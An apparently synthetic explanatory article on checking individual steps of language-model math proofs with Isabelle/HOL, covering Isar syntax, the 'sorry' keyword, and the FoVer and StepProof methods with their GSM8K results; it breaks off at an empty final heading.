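# Checking the steps of language-model proofs with Isabelle/HOL

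## What does it mean to check one step of a model's proof in Isabelle/HOL?

Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Researchers have recently applied it to the output of large language models, which write mathematical solutions as a series of steps. Someone reading such a solution often wants to know which step is wrong, but Isabelle is slightly awkward to use for this because its designers built it to accept or reject whole proofs.

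### Right answers from wrong steps

A language model usually writes out intermediate steps before it answers a mathematical question. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. For example, a small exercise in *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) is to show that √((x−1)²) + |x−2| equals 1 for a number x between 1 and 2. A correct chain of thought has three steps. Since x is greater than 1, the square root is x − 1. Since x is less than 2, the absolute value is 2 − x. The sum is therefore (x − 1) + (2 − x), which is 1.

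Now suppose that a model writes that the square root is x and that the absolute value is 1 − x. Both claims are false for every x in the range. At x = 1.5, for example, the root and the absolute value are both 0.5, but the model's formulas give 1.5 and −0.5. The two errors cancel because x + (1 − x) is also 1, so the last line is right. A grader who looks only at that line would give the solution full marks. In this exercise the question itself contains the 1, so a correct last line is almost no evidence that the steps above it are correct.

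A common automatic method of labelling steps as right or wrong has the same weakness. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how often it reaches the correct final answer. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting labels as noisy, as one would expect, since a model can recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one. A proof assistant can test more directly whether the step follows from what came before it.

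### Higher-order logic

The "HOL" in Isabelle/HOL stands for higher-order logic. In first-order logic, the more familiar system, "for all" and "there exists" range only over individuals, such as numbers or points. In higher-order logic, they can also range over functions and sets.

Cantor's theorem needs this. Nipkow (2021), in *Programming and Proving in Isabelle/HOL*, the introductory tutorial to the system, uses it as a running example. Take any collection of things, and any function f that assigns to each thing a set of such things. Then f misses at least one set. In symbols:

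∀f. ∃A. ∀a. f a ≠ A

Here a stands for an individual, but A stands for a set and f for a function, so no first-order formula about the individuals can state the theorem directly. A first-order theory of sets can state it by counting sets and functions as individuals, but that changes the subject matter to fit the logic. To prove the theorem, let D be the set of all x that are not members of f x. If f a were equal to D for some a, then a would be a member of D exactly when it was not, which is impossible.

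Higher-order logic in Isabelle is also typed, which means every expression has a type, such as natural number, integer, real number, or function from one type to another. Types matter for the exercise above because Isabelle's standard library, Main, does not contain the real numbers. Using them requires importing a larger library, Complex_Main. Without that import, Isabelle would treat "sqrt" as the name of an arbitrary function, and the exercise would be unprovable.

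### Why acceptance by Isabelle is worth something

Proof assistants are also called interactive theorem provers. Typically, the user states a theorem and writes some of the proof. The system checks it and reports which claims it could not establish and what remains to be shown, and the user revises. A program can take the user's place, submitting a language model's text and collecting the error messages.

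Like any large piece of software, Isabelle has bugs, but its design gives us reason to trust its results. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) traces this design to Robin Milner's work on an earlier system, Edinburgh LCF. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains that Milner made "theorem" an abstract data type in the programming language in which he wrote the prover. Code elsewhere in the system can use theorems, but it can make one only by starting from an axiom or applying an inference rule to existing theorems. For example, a program that holds the theorems "A implies B" and "A" can call the rule that yields "B", but it can't simply declare the formula "B" a theorem. The language's compiler enforces this restriction through ordinary type checking. Isabelle allows one exception, discussed below, which is important for checking single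 steps.

The kernel is the small part of the code that implements the axioms and rules. Many thousands of lines of other code provide proof search, notation and convenience features, and all of it has to go through the kernel to produce a theorem. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) explains that a bug in these surrounding tools can cause an error message when the kernel rejects a proof, but cannot cause Isabelle to prove something false. Acceptance is therefore much more informative than rejection. A rejected proof may be wrong, or a tool outside the kernel may have failed to turn it into inferences the kernel accepts.

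Paulson points out that a sceptic still has to trust the kernel, because a system of this design does not produce a certificate that someone else could check independently. The kernel also guarantees only that a formula follows from the axioms and assumptions, not that the formula means what its author intended.

### Isar, line by line

Users write structured proofs for Isabelle in a language called Isar, which requires them to state each intermediate claim. In Isabelle's older style, a proof is a list of commands, and a reader has to run it to find out what each command achieved. Nipkow compares these scripts to assembly language. Isar's explicit claims were meant to help human readers, but they also make it possible to check a proof step by step, because a checker needs a stated claim to judge.

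Hu and colleagues' system translates English proofs into Isar one sentence at a time. They give a formal version of the exercise, which the table shows next to a paraphrase of the English.

| English | Isar |
|---|---|
| Given that 1 < x | `assumes h0: "1 < x"` |
| and that x < 2, | `and h1: "x < 2"` |
| show that √((x−1)²) + ∣x−2∣ is 1. | `shows "sqrt((x - 1)^2) + abs(x - 2) = 1"` |
| The root √((x−1)²) is x−1, because x is above 1. | `have h2: "sqrt((x - 1)^2) = x - 1" using h0 by simp` |
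| The absolute value ∣x−2∣ is 2−x, because x is below 2. | `have h3: "abs(x - 2) = 2 - x" using h1 by simp` |
| So the sum is x−1+2−x, which comes to 1. | `show ?thesis using h2 h3 by simp` |

The first three rows state the theorem. The keyword "assumes" introduces what the proof may take for granted, and "shows" introduces the goal. The labels h0 and h1 name the assumptions so that later lines can refer to them. Quotation marks separate the mathematics from the Isar keywords.

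The other three rows are the proof, and each contains a claim and a justification. The keyword "have" introduces an intermediate claim, while "show" introduces a claim that settles the goal. The term "?thesis" is an abbreviation for the goal as the theorem stated it. The phrase "using h0" makes the fact named h0 available to the justification, and "by simp" names a proof method, an automatic procedure that must prove the whole claim. If it can't, Isabelle reports an error at that line.

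Proofs by language models also very often use the keyword "then", which does not occur in this proof. It passes the fact from the previous line to the current step, so the step doesn't have to name it. The last line could also be written `then show ?thesis using h2 by simp`, where "then" supplies h3.

The method simp rewrites a formula using a stock of equations, each applied from left to right, to simplify it, ideally to "True". One of Nipkow's examples is the inequality 0 + Suc 0 ≤ Suc 0 + x on the natural numbers, where Suc n means n + 1. A rule that 0 + n equals n reduces the left side to Suc 0. A second rule moves Suc outwards, turning the right side into Suc (0 + x). A third rule removes one Suc from each side, which leaves 0 ≤ 0 + x, and the rule that 0 is at most any natural number turns this into True.

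In the line for h2, simp has to fill in more: the square root of a square is an absolute value, the absolute value of a nonnegative number is the number itself, and x − 1 is nonnegative because x is greater than 1. Neither the formal line nor the English sentence states these facts. Isabelle is usable on a model's steps in large part because a proof method can often fill in the obvious parts that people and models skip, so one formal line can correspond to one ordinary sentence.

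The auto method rewrites as simp does and also handles simple logic and sets. Blast is good at logic and sets but can do very little with equality, and arith handles linear arithmetic, meaning formulas in which variables are added and compared but not multiplied together. These methods "only differ in how incomplete they are", as Nipkow puts it, because no proof method for higher-order logic can prove every true claim.

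A user who does not know which method or library facts will work can try Sledgehammer, which selects hundreds of possibly relevant facts and sends them with the claim to several external automatic provers. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer returns a short piece of Isabelle text that typically reconstructs the proof with inferences through the kernel, so the user does not have to trust the external prover (Blanchette, 2025, *Hammering Away*).

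### Sorry

The keyword "sorry" is the exception to Milner's rule. An author can write it in place of a justification, as in `have h2: "sqrt((x - 1)^2) = x - 1" sorry`, and Isabelle then accepts the claim without proof, even if the claim is false.

Isabelle's reference manual calls sorry a "fake proof" and says that facts which emerge from fake proofs "are not the real thing". The keyword works only during interactive development or if the user has switched on the quick_and_dirty option. It is implemented by the function cheat_tac in Makarius's *Pure/skip_proof.ML*, and it calls an oracle, Isabelle's term for a mechanism that produces a theorem without deriving it from the rules. The call leaves a mark on the result. If a proof uses sorry for h2 and then uses h2 to reach the goal, the final theorem also carries the mark, which the command thm_oracles will show.

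People often plan a proof from the top down using `sorry`, a command that makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof. They write the main claims, put `sorry` after each, check that the claims together give the theorem, and then replace each `sorry` with a proof, one at a time. Until they finish, some claims are proved and the others are only assumed. To check a single step of a model's proof, Kamoi and colleagues use `sorry` to assume every claim except the one being tested.

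### Two kinds of check

It helps to have precise terms for what is under test. Write Γ for the premises: the assumptions of the theorem together with the definitions and library facts that Isabelle has loaded. Write P1, P2 and so on for the claims of the successive steps. The local obligation of step i is then

Γ, P1, …, P(i−1) ⊢ P(i)

where the symbol ⊢ means that what stands on its right follows from what stands on its left. In the exercise, the local obligation of the third step is that the sum equals 1, given that x lies between 1 and 2, that the root is x − 1, and that the absolute value is 2 − x.

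A step check tests one local obligation and assumes the earlier steps, proved or not. A whole-solution check tests the complete proof against the stated theorem and does not allow `sorry`.

The bad solution from the beginning shows how checking each step differs from checking the whole solution. In the Isar version, the first line is the claim `sqrt((x - 1)^2) = x`, to be proved from h0. The claim is false whenever x is greater than 1, so no method can prove it and the line fails. The second line, `abs(x - 2) = 1 - x` from h1, also fails. The third line assumes both claims and concludes that the sum is 1, which follows by substitution, so it passes. The whole-solution check correctly rejects the proof, and the step checks locate the errors in the first two lines.

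Taken literally, the definition above lets the second line rely on everything before it, including the false claim about the root. That claim contradicts the assumption that x is greater than 1, and anything follows from contradictory premises, so the second step's obligation holds. The line fails in practice only because it says "using h1", which gives simp just x < 2. If it had also cited h0 and the false first claim, a capable method could have found the contradiction and proved the line.

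Isabelle's check is somewhat narrower than the local obligation. It tests whether one method can prove the claim from the facts given in the line and those the method uses by default. If it can, the obligation holds. A failure may mean that the obligation does not hold, that the author cited the wrong fact, or that the chosen method was too weak. A correct claim about the root would also fail if its line cited h1 instead of h0, because x < 2 alone does not imply it. At x = 0, the root is 1, but x − 1 is −1.

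### Who writes the formal text

Everything so far has taken for granted that the step is already in Isar. There are two ways in which it can get there.

In the work of Kamoi and colleagues, the model writes directly in Isar. In one example, a word problem about people's ages, the model reaches 33 + 24 and then writes `then have "Simon_current_age = 57" using assms by simp`, where `assms` is a built-in name for all the theorem's assumptions. Isabelle checks the exact line the model wrote, so the result applies directly to the model's own step.

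In the work of Hu and colleagues, the solution is in English, so a language model first has to translate each sentence into formal language. This kind of automatic translation is usually called autoformalization. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) define it as the automatic transformation of an informal expression into a well-formed formal one that is semantically equivalent by some stated criterion. They distinguish that criterion from what a computer can test in its place, because a program cannot simply compute whether a formal expression is equivalent to an English sentence. Isabelle checks the formal line, not the English, so its result applies to the original sentence only if the translation is faithful.

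The two situations overlap somewhat, because the age problem also began as a word problem in English. Before any model wrote a proof, Kamoi and colleagues had a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, translate the problem into a formal theorem with "assumes" and "shows". Their data therefore depended on translation for the theorems, though not for the proof steps.

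## How can Isabelle give a verdict on every step when it stops at the first error?

By default, Isabelle stops at the first error in a proof. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the whole proof works, since a single error makes it fail. But if a model has written nine steps and the second is wrong, the last seven get no verdict. Kamoi and colleagues and Hu and colleagues got around this with two methods that behave quite differently once a solution contains a mistake.

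### Earlier systems checked whole solutions

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-stage method for producing formal proofs of theorems already stated in Isabelle. First, a person or a language model drafts a proof in ordinary English. Then Codex, a language model, turns the draft into a sketch, an Isar proof that states the intermediate claims without justifying them. Finally, an automatic prover tries to justify each claim, first with eleven standard proof methods and then with Sledgehammer. If it can't justify every claim, the whole attempt fails. Otherwise, Isabelle checks the finished proof against the theorem, and the researchers reject any proof that contains `sorry`.

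"Draft, Sketch, and Prove" tested this method on miniF2F, a set of 488 high-school competition problems. On the half reserved for testing, the automatic prover alone proved 20.9% of the theorems. With sketches from human drafts it proved 39.3%, and with drafts by Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, 38.9%. The system made 100 attempts per problem and needed only one to succeed, so most attempts could fail.

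A failed attempt doesn't by itself show whether the draft was wrong, the translation was wrong or the prover was too weak, and it leaves the later steps untested. For example, one of the problems, from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to show that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. The human draft uses (a, b) for the greatest common divisor of a and b, and correctly argues that (21n + 4, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 1) = 1. Codex copied the brackets into Isabelle, where (a, b) means an ordered pair. Two pairs are equal only if their first entries are equal, and 21n + 4 is never equal to 7n + 1 for a natural number n. The attempt therefore failed at the sketch's first claim, which was false even though the human's step was right.

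A wrong draft can still lead to an accepted formal proof. Jiang and colleagues read 50 of the Minerva drafts that had led to accepted proofs and found that 21 were wrong. Sixteen contained an identifiable bad step, and five only restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 cases the prover had found a proof mostly without the draft's help, and in the other eight Codex had dropped or corrected the bad steps. One of the wrong drafts uses garbled algebra to argue for Bernoulli's inequality, that 1 + nx ≤ (1 + x)ⁿ when x > −1. The formal proof skips the algebra and cites Bernoulli's inequality from Isabelle's library, so it proves the theorem but provides no evidence that the draft is correct.

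*Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) uses whole-solution checks to choose between answers. Majority voting, a common way to get better answers from a model, samples many solutions and takes the most frequent answer. The system in the paper samples 64 solutions per problem and counts only the verified ones. For each solution, it extracts the answer, adds it to the problem in the form "Show that it is 56", and has a model translate the result into a formal theorem. A model then sketches the solution in Isar, and Isabelle's automation works through the steps in order. If it can't prove one of them, the system treats the theorem as unverified. The system tries ten translations of each solution and keeps the solution if any of them passes. If no solution passes, it counts all 64.

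On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, majority voting over Minerva's solutions gave the right answer 67.2% of the time. Verification raised this to 71.4% when Minerva also did the translation, and to 79.4% when GPT-3.5 translated the problem statements. To help pick an answer from 64 solutions, the check only has to be right more often than not, because 63 others remain if it wrongly discards a correct one. Someone who wants a verdict on the steps of one particular solution has no others to fall back on.

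The checks also tested the answers more than the steps. When Zhou and colleagues left out the solution's steps and had the automation prove each theorem directly, the share of problems solved fell only from 31.9% to 29.2% in number theory and from 61.8% to 60.7% in algebra, so most of the benefit did not depend on checking the reasoning.

Two details of their work also apply to single steps. A bad translation can produce a theorem with contradictory assumptions, such as x > 0 and x < 0, from which anything follows. To catch such theorems, the system replaces the goal with "False" and discards the theorem if the automation can prove it. Also, if a translation makes the numbers in 1 − 2 + 3 natural numbers, Isabelle evaluates the expression to 3 rather than 2, because natural numbers can't be negative and Isabelle sets 1 − 2 to 0.

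### One run for each step

FoVer, a method by Kamoi and colleagues, starts from a complete Isar proof written by a language model. After a first run confirms that Isabelle can parse the proof, the program makes one copy for each step. In each copy, it keeps the justification of that step and replaces all the others with `sorry`. Isabelle then runs once on each copy. Since it accepts every line with `sorry`, an error can only come from the step whose justification was kept. FoVer labels that step "correct" if Isabelle reports no error and "incorrect" otherwise.

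Their example comes from a word problem about Betty, who is saving for a wallet that costs 100 dollars. She has half of that, her parents give her 15 dollars, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The task is to find how much more she needs. The formal theorem assumes these facts and two definitions: the total is the sum of the three amounts, and the missing amount is the cost minus the total. The goal is to prove that the missing amount is 5. All quantities are natural numbers.

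The proof has nine steps. With shorter variable names, the copy that tests step 6 looks like this:

```
have "savings = cost div 2" sorry
then have "savings = 50" sorry
have "grandparents = 2 * parents" sorry
then have "grandparents = 30" sorry
then have "parents + grandparents = 45" sorry
then have "total = 95" using assms by simp
then have "missing = cost - total" sorry
then have "missing = 5" sorry
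thus ?thesis sorry
```

Here "div" is whole-number division and "thus" is short for "then show". In step 6, `simp` replaces the total with the sum that defines it, fills in 50, 15 and 30, and gets 95 = 95, so the step passes. The other eight copies pass too. The lines after the target don't affect its label, because Isar passes facts only to later lines.

Isabelle took about 3 seconds per step on average, so the nine runs for the wallet proof would take about 27 seconds one after another. Because no run needs the result of another, they can also run in parallel, and Kamoi and colleagues used 40 processes. At the same rate, the 20,000 steps in the theorem-proving part of their dataset would take almost 17 hours in one process but 25 minutes in 40.

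FoVer can also label steps when a whole-solution check would be useless. The age problem mentioned earlier is one of its published examples, and its formal theorem is false. The theorem adds a garbled term, 2010 − 2022 + 2005, to Simon's current age of 57 and states that the result, his age in 2010, is 50. The term is 1993 in ordinary arithmetic and 2005 in Isabelle's natural numbers, where 2010 − 2022 is 0. Because the theorem can't be proved, a whole-solution check would reject every solution for the same reason. The separate runs still give different verdicts on different steps. The line that simplifies 33 + 24 to 57 passes, and so does the line that copies the garbled term. The next line replaces the term with 83, which is wrong in either arithmetic, and gets the label "incorrect".

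### A false total

Kamoi and colleagues give only the correct form of the wallet proof. To see how the method handles an error, suppose the model makes an addition error in step 6 and writes `total = 90`, with everything else unchanged. Suppose also that every line ends with `using assms by simp`, the model's usual justification. The facts each line receives then determine its label.

| Step | Claim | Facts available to `simp` | Label |
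|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `savings = cost div 2` | assumptions | correct |
| 2 | `savings = 50` | assumptions, step 1 | correct |
| 3 | `grandparents = 2 * parents` | assumptions | correct |
| 4 | `grandparents = 30` | assumptions, step 3 | correct |
| 5 | `parents + grandparents = 45` | assumptions, step 4 | correct |
| 6 | `total = 90` | assumptions, step 5 | incorrect |
| 7 | `missing = cost - total` | assumptions, step 6 | correct |
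| 8 | `missing = 5` | assumptions, step 7 | correct |
| 9 | the goal, `missing = 5` | assumptions, step 8 | correct |

Step 6 fails because `simp` reduces the claim to 95 = 90. Step 7 passes because its claim is one of the theorem's assumptions. The result looks ideal, with one mistake and one "incorrect" label.

Someone reading the solution from top to bottom would probably object to step 8, which gives a missing amount of 5 after a cost of 100 and a total of 90. Isabelle accepts the step because its proof doesn't use the 90. The keyword "then" passes on only the claim of step 7, and `simp` recalculates the total from the assumptions, which give 95.

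Now suppose the model uses the false total in its next step and writes `then have "missing = 10" using assms by simp`. This subtraction is right for a total of 90, so the step passes even though the missing amount is really 5. The run has assumed the false total, so it tests only whether the new claim follows from it. This is arguably the right result for finding errors, because the model made only one mistake, in the addition, and labeling the subtraction "incorrect" would wrongly suggest a second.

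The line would also pass if the model had written `missing = 7`, because its premises contradict each other, as they could have in the square-root exercise. Step 6 gives a total of 90 and the assumptions give 95, so `simp` can turn the definition of the total into 90 = 95, which is `False`, and then even `0 = 1` would pass. The "correct" label on `missing = 10` therefore doesn't show whether the subtraction is right.

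A narrower justification would help here too. If the line cited only the cost, the definition of the missing amount and the false total, Isabelle could derive a missing amount of 10 but not 7. But the model usually writes `using assms`, which passes every assumption to every line, including the ones that contradict the error.

The label also depends on where the claim appears. If the model leaves step 7 in place and writes `missing = 10` in step 8, `simp` no longer receives the false total. It computes 5 from the assumptions and rejects 10. So the same claim, from the same mistake, is labelled "correct" directly after the false total and "incorrect" one line later. FoVer assumes that all the other steps are correct, but a proof method can only use an assumed step if the line passes that step to it.

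One could detect some of these cases with the test that Zhou and colleagues apply to theorems. When a step passes, a program would replace its claim with "False", keep the same facts, and run Isabelle again. If Isabelle proves "False", the facts contradict each other, and the original pass is not evidence that the step is correct. This test would roughly double the number of runs for steps that pass, and it would miss any contradiction that the proof method is too weak to find.

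People who label solutions by hand face a similar question about the steps after an error. In ProcessBench, a collection of model solutions that Kamoi and colleagues use for evaluation, annotators mark only the earliest error in each solution, so they don't have to decide whether later steps that build on it are right or wrong.

### Adding one sentence at a time

StepProof, the sentence-by-sentence system of Hu and colleagues, puts the Isar translation of each sentence on a stack, a list from which only the newest item can be removed. Isabelle checks the new line together with the lines already on the stack. If the line passes, the system gives the model the English and formal text so far, and the model translates the next sentence.

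If the line fails, the system removes only that line and keeps everything below it on the stack. The model can then translate the sentence again, or the user can rewrite it. The user can also select HOLD, which suspends the sentence and lets the proof continue as if that sentence were true. The interface shows verified sentences in green and suspended ones in yellow. When the user enters QED, the system combines all the steps and checks them against the theorem. Hu and colleagues don't explain how this last check treats a sentence that is still on hold. It can count as a check of the whole solution only if somebody proves that sentence first, because a held sentence, like a claim with `sorry`, is accepted without proof.

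The main advantage of the stack is that it keeps the good translations when a later sentence is translated badly. Suppose a proof has five steps, and each translation of a step has an even chance of passing. A model that translates the whole proof at once succeeds one time in 32, so it needs 32 attempts on average, or 160 translated steps. A system that keeps each success needs an average of two tries per step, or ten in total.

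Real steps are less regular than this. Hu and colleagues report that most steps that can pass do so within a few tries, while many others can't pass however often they are retried, because their sentences contain nothing for Isabelle to prove.

### The tests on GSM8K

Hu and colleagues tested StepProof on the correct English solutions that come with GSM8K, so a perfect system would have verified all of them. The translator was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with one worked example in its prompt. Isabelle had only the Main library, which does not include the real numbers. The researchers chose Main to get a uniform standard, and they expect that more libraries would improve the results considerably.

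In a single attempt, StepProof verified 6.1% of the solutions, compared with 5.3% when the same model translated each solution in one piece. Hu and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 15.1%, which is right as a ratio, but the difference is 0.8 percentage points. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so StepProof verified about 80 solutions and the other method about 70. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, which is more than the difference. A paired comparison would be better because both methods ran on the same problems, but it would require knowing which problems each of them passed. The single-attempt test therefore gives little reason to think that StepProof verifies more solutions. That isn't very surprising, since a system that never retries can't benefit much from keeping the steps that passed.

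The difference in speed looks more reliable. Checking a successful proof in Isabelle took 130 seconds on average with StepProof and 215 seconds with whole-proof translation. The times vary a lot, with standard deviations of about 73 and 144 seconds, but with 70 to 80 proofs for each method, a gap of 85 seconds is unlikely to be due to chance. Translating the proof was also faster with StepProof, at 5.8 seconds against 9.5. However, these averages leave out the time spent on failed attempts, which were about 94% of the total, and the two methods may have succeeded on different problems.

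StepProof's result rose to 27.9% when each failed step could be retried up to ten times. Hu and colleagues also ran the method of Zhou and colleagues, replacing the original models with Llama 3 8B, and got 25.3% after 64 attempts. StepProof's lead of 2.6 points is about 34 problems.

Comparing StepProof's ten retries with the baseline's 64 attempts makes StepProof look more efficient than it was, because the ten are retries of a single step and the 64 are attempts at a complete solution. GSM8K solutions have four or five steps on average, and a five-step solution could use up to 55 translations, including the first try at each step. That is fairly close to 64 calls to the model, but StepProof's calls had a lower limit on text. Each output could have at most 256 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), while a whole proof could have 1,024. If the 1,024-token limit also applied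 to the 64-attempt baseline, StepProof could generate at most about 14,000 tokens for a five-step problem, against 65,000 for the baseline. StepProof probably got a slightly better result from less text, but nobody has compared the methods using equal amounts of computation.

The same comparison lists majority voting with the smallest Minerva model at 16.2%. This is an odd baseline because it measures how often the model's answer is right, which requires no formal proof. The number also seems too low. Zhou and colleagues report 27.7% for majority voting with that model and 15.2% for a single sample, so 16.2% may be a single-sample result.

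How much of each solution passed is more relevant to checking single steps. Hu and colleagues define a solution's step pass rate as the share of its steps that Isabelle verifies, so three verified steps out of six give a rate of 0.5. They report cumulative figures for Llama 3 8B and for GLM4 9B, another small open model. The figures below are converted into separate groups.

| Share of steps verified | Llama 3, one attempt | Llama 3, ten attempts | GLM4, one attempt | GLM4, ten attempts |
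|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 50.5% | 83.9% | 55.4% |
| Some, but under half | 5.8% | 11.4% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Half or more, but not all | 8.5% | 10.2% | 8.6% | 19.9% |
| All | 6.1% | 27.9% | 4.8% | 22.0% |

With Llama 3, half of the solutions had no verified step even after ten attempts. Four or five simple arithmetic steps are unlikely to fail together so often for unrelated reasons. The count may stop at the first step that fails for good, so that a solution with a bad first sentence scores zero whatever comes later. Or something may affect all the steps of a solution at once, such as a bad translation of the problem or numbers that Main can't handle. Hu and colleagues don't say whether the system continued past a failed step in these tests. If it didn't, the step pass rate measures how far the system got, and the later steps have no verdict.

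These solutions were correct, so the tests measure how often StepProof accepts good steps but not how well it catches bad ones.

Regardless of these rates, working sentence by sentence makes it easier to match each formal line to its original sentence, which a system must do to tell a user which sentence failed. When a model translates a whole proof, it can copy the sentences into the formal text as comments, but it often leaves them out. Hu and colleagues report a "comments rate", apparently the share of formal proofs with such comments, of 31.3% for the whole-proof baseline and 100% for StepProof. StepProof reaches 100% because it translates one sentence at a time, so the source of each piece of formal text is already known.

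### Separate runs or a growing proof

Suppose the solution to the wallet problem is in English and its sixth sentence gives Betty the false total of 90 dollars. StepProof translates and verifies the first five sentences. Every faithful translation of the sixth fails, and after ten retries StepProof has five passes, one failure and no verdict on the last three sentences. If the user corrects the total to 95, the remaining sentences can pass and the final check can succeed. FoVer, given the same solution in Isar, labels all nine steps without any correction.

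This difference comes from what each method assumes. FoVer assumes all the other steps, proved or not, so a pass means only that the claim follows from the premises supplied for that step, which may include a falsehood. StepProof assumes only what Isabelle has already verified, unless the user puts a sentence on hold. Without holds, a pass means that the formal claim follows from the theorem's assumptions alone, and the contradiction between 90 and 95 can't arise because the 90 never stays on the stack. If the user puts the false total on hold, StepProof can reach the last three sentences, but like FoVer, it may then accept a claim because its premises contradict each other.

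The published times are harder to compare. With four or five steps per proof, StepProof's 130 seconds come to around 26 to 33 seconds per step, against about 3 for FoVer. But StepProof ran on a desktop computer with eight processor cores and FoVer on a server with 64-core processors, and they checked different proofs. More fundamentally, StepProof has to work in order. The model can't translate the seventh sentence until Isabelle has verified the sixth or the user has put it on hold, so extra processors can speed up a batch of solutions but not the steps within one solution. If Isabelle also proves all the earlier steps again whenever a new one arrives, a five-step proof requires 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 step proofs, even if every translation passes on the first attempt. FoVer would need five and could run them all at the same time.

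## What form must a model's output take before Isabelle can check it?

FoVer starts from a complete Isar proof, and StepProof needs an Isar line for each sentence. In both systems a language model writes that text, and Isabelle can't judge the mathematics until the text meets several conditions that have nothing to do with whether the step is right. One of the rejected proofs that Kamoi and colleagues print is a good example. Weng earns 12 dollars an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes, and the task is to show that she earns 10 dollars. With shorter variable names, the proof looks like this:

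```
theorem example:
  assumes "(wage::real) = 12"
    and "(minutes::real) = 50"
    and "(hours::real) = minutes / 60"
    and "(earnings::real) = wage * hours"
  shows "earnings = 10"
proof -
  have "wage / 60 = 0.20" sorry
  then have "minutes × (wage / 60) = 10" sorry
  then have "earnings = 10" sorry
  thus ?thesis sorry
qed
```

The arithmetic is correct, since 50 minutes at 20 cents a minute comes to 10 dollars. Isabelle still rejects the proof because of the × in the second step.

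### Symbols, types and libraries

Isabelle uses an asterisk for multiplication and × for the product of two sets. The phrase "inner syntax error" in the error message means that the problem is in the mathematics between the quotation marks, not in the Isar keywords around it.

Isabelle files store the symbol ∀ as the code `\<forall>`, which the editor displays as ∀. A program that sends text to Isabelle without the editor may have to supply the code itself. A prompt in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a paper on autoformalization, therefore forbids the ordinary logical symbols and lists the code the model must write for each one.

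Every quantity also needs a type. The annotation `::real` specifies that the wage is a real number, since a bare 12 could also be a natural number or an integer. The type can determine whether the theorem is true. With natural numbers and whole-number division, 50 minutes would be 50 div 60 = 0 hours, so Weng would earn nothing and the goal would be false. Isabelle can often infer a type from context. The square-root exercise has no annotations because `sqrt` applies only to real numbers, so x must be real. A word problem made of plain numbers usually lacks such context.

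The theorem's header has to contain everything the proof may use. Isabelle needs a statement to prove, so the model has to turn a word problem's question into a goal that includes an answer, and turn each condition into an assumption. If it leaves out the assumption that the hours are the minutes divided by 60, then "hours" stands for an arbitrary number, and a correct step about Weng's earnings becomes unprovable.

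A smaller difficulty is choosing how to open the proof. `proof -` leaves the goal as it is, while plain `proof` first applies a standard rule to it. *IsaMini* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints a proof that √2 is irrational, which correctly opens with plain `proof`. The standard rule for "is not a member of" changes the task to assuming that √2 is rational and deriving `False`. An equation between numbers normally has no such rule, so plain `proof` fails before Isabelle reaches the first step. The model therefore has to match the opening to the kind of goal before it writes any of the mathematics.

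Inside the proof, each step should make one claim and name a method that can prove it. People often write several claims in a row, as in a = b = c = d, and Isar has a notation for this. When a model translated the whole square-root proof at once, it first stated that the sum equals (x − 1) + (2 − x). It then wrote `also have "... = 1"`, where the dots stand for the right-hand side of the previous equation, and used `finally` to conclude that the sum equals 1. Hu and colleagues found that models handle long chains of equations badly and often repeat the same text over and over. They advise splitting the chain into separate steps, which also gives the proof method less to prove at each one.

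Lastly, Isabelle must have loaded a library that contains the concepts in the step. Main, the only library in StepProof's tests, covers natural numbers, integers, divisibility, remainders, sets and lists. It doesn't include fractions, real numbers or complex numbers, so it also lacks limits and derivatives. Some parts of elementary number theory, including the definition of a prime number, are in neither Main nor Complex_Main.

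The lack of fractions matters even for grade-school arithmetic, where solutions are full of halves, percentages and prices. With Main alone, a model can't translate the sentence that Weng earns 0.2 dollars a minute. It could avoid the fraction by multiplying first, since 12 × 50 div 60 is exactly 10, but then the formal line would no longer correspond to the sentence. I expect this accounts for a fair share of the GSM8K solutions in which StepProof verified nothing, though nobody has rerun the test with Complex_Main.

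### Testing the format alone

Before FoVer tests individual steps, it replaces every justification in the proof with `sorry`, which makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof, and runs Isabelle once. An error can then only mean that Isabelle couldn't parse a claim, that the types don't match, or that the proof is badly structured. A false claim such as 2 + 2 = 5 would still pass. If the proof fails, the model writes another until one passes.

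Because `sorry` replaces the whole justification, the test can't catch a misspelled method or a reference to a nonexistent fact. These mistakes cause an error only in the later run for the step, and the step is then labelled "incorrect" even if its claim is true.

Kamoi and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt to teach the model the format. In one of them, Gloria has $150 and sells trees for $2,000, $7,200 and $120,000, which gives her $129,350. She then buys a cabin for $129,000. She should have $350 left, but both the theorem and its proof give $200. It isn't clear whether this error is deliberate. It probably does little harm, because the example is meant to show what a proof looks like, and FoVer needs proofs with mistakes. Half of the labels in the finished dataset are "incorrect".

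The format requirement has more effect on which mathematics gets into the data. Kamoi and colleagues chose problems at the level of GSM8K to keep the checking simple, though they expect newer models to write valid formal text for harder problems. Resampling selects further within the easy problems, since the proof about Weng was correct but was rejected because of a symbol. If models make more such errors with fractions than with whole numbers, the dataset will contain fewer fractions than the original problems did.

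FoVer's other data source is artificial logic puzzles, which are checked by the Z3 solver rather than Isabelle. FoVer removed every puzzle whose solution makes a temporary assumption and prompted the models not to argue by contradiction, because a program that tests each step separately can't detect whether a solution later withdraws an assumption. The logic data therefore contains no proofs by contradiction, one of the most common forms of mathematical argument.

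### Rewriting a solution for the checker

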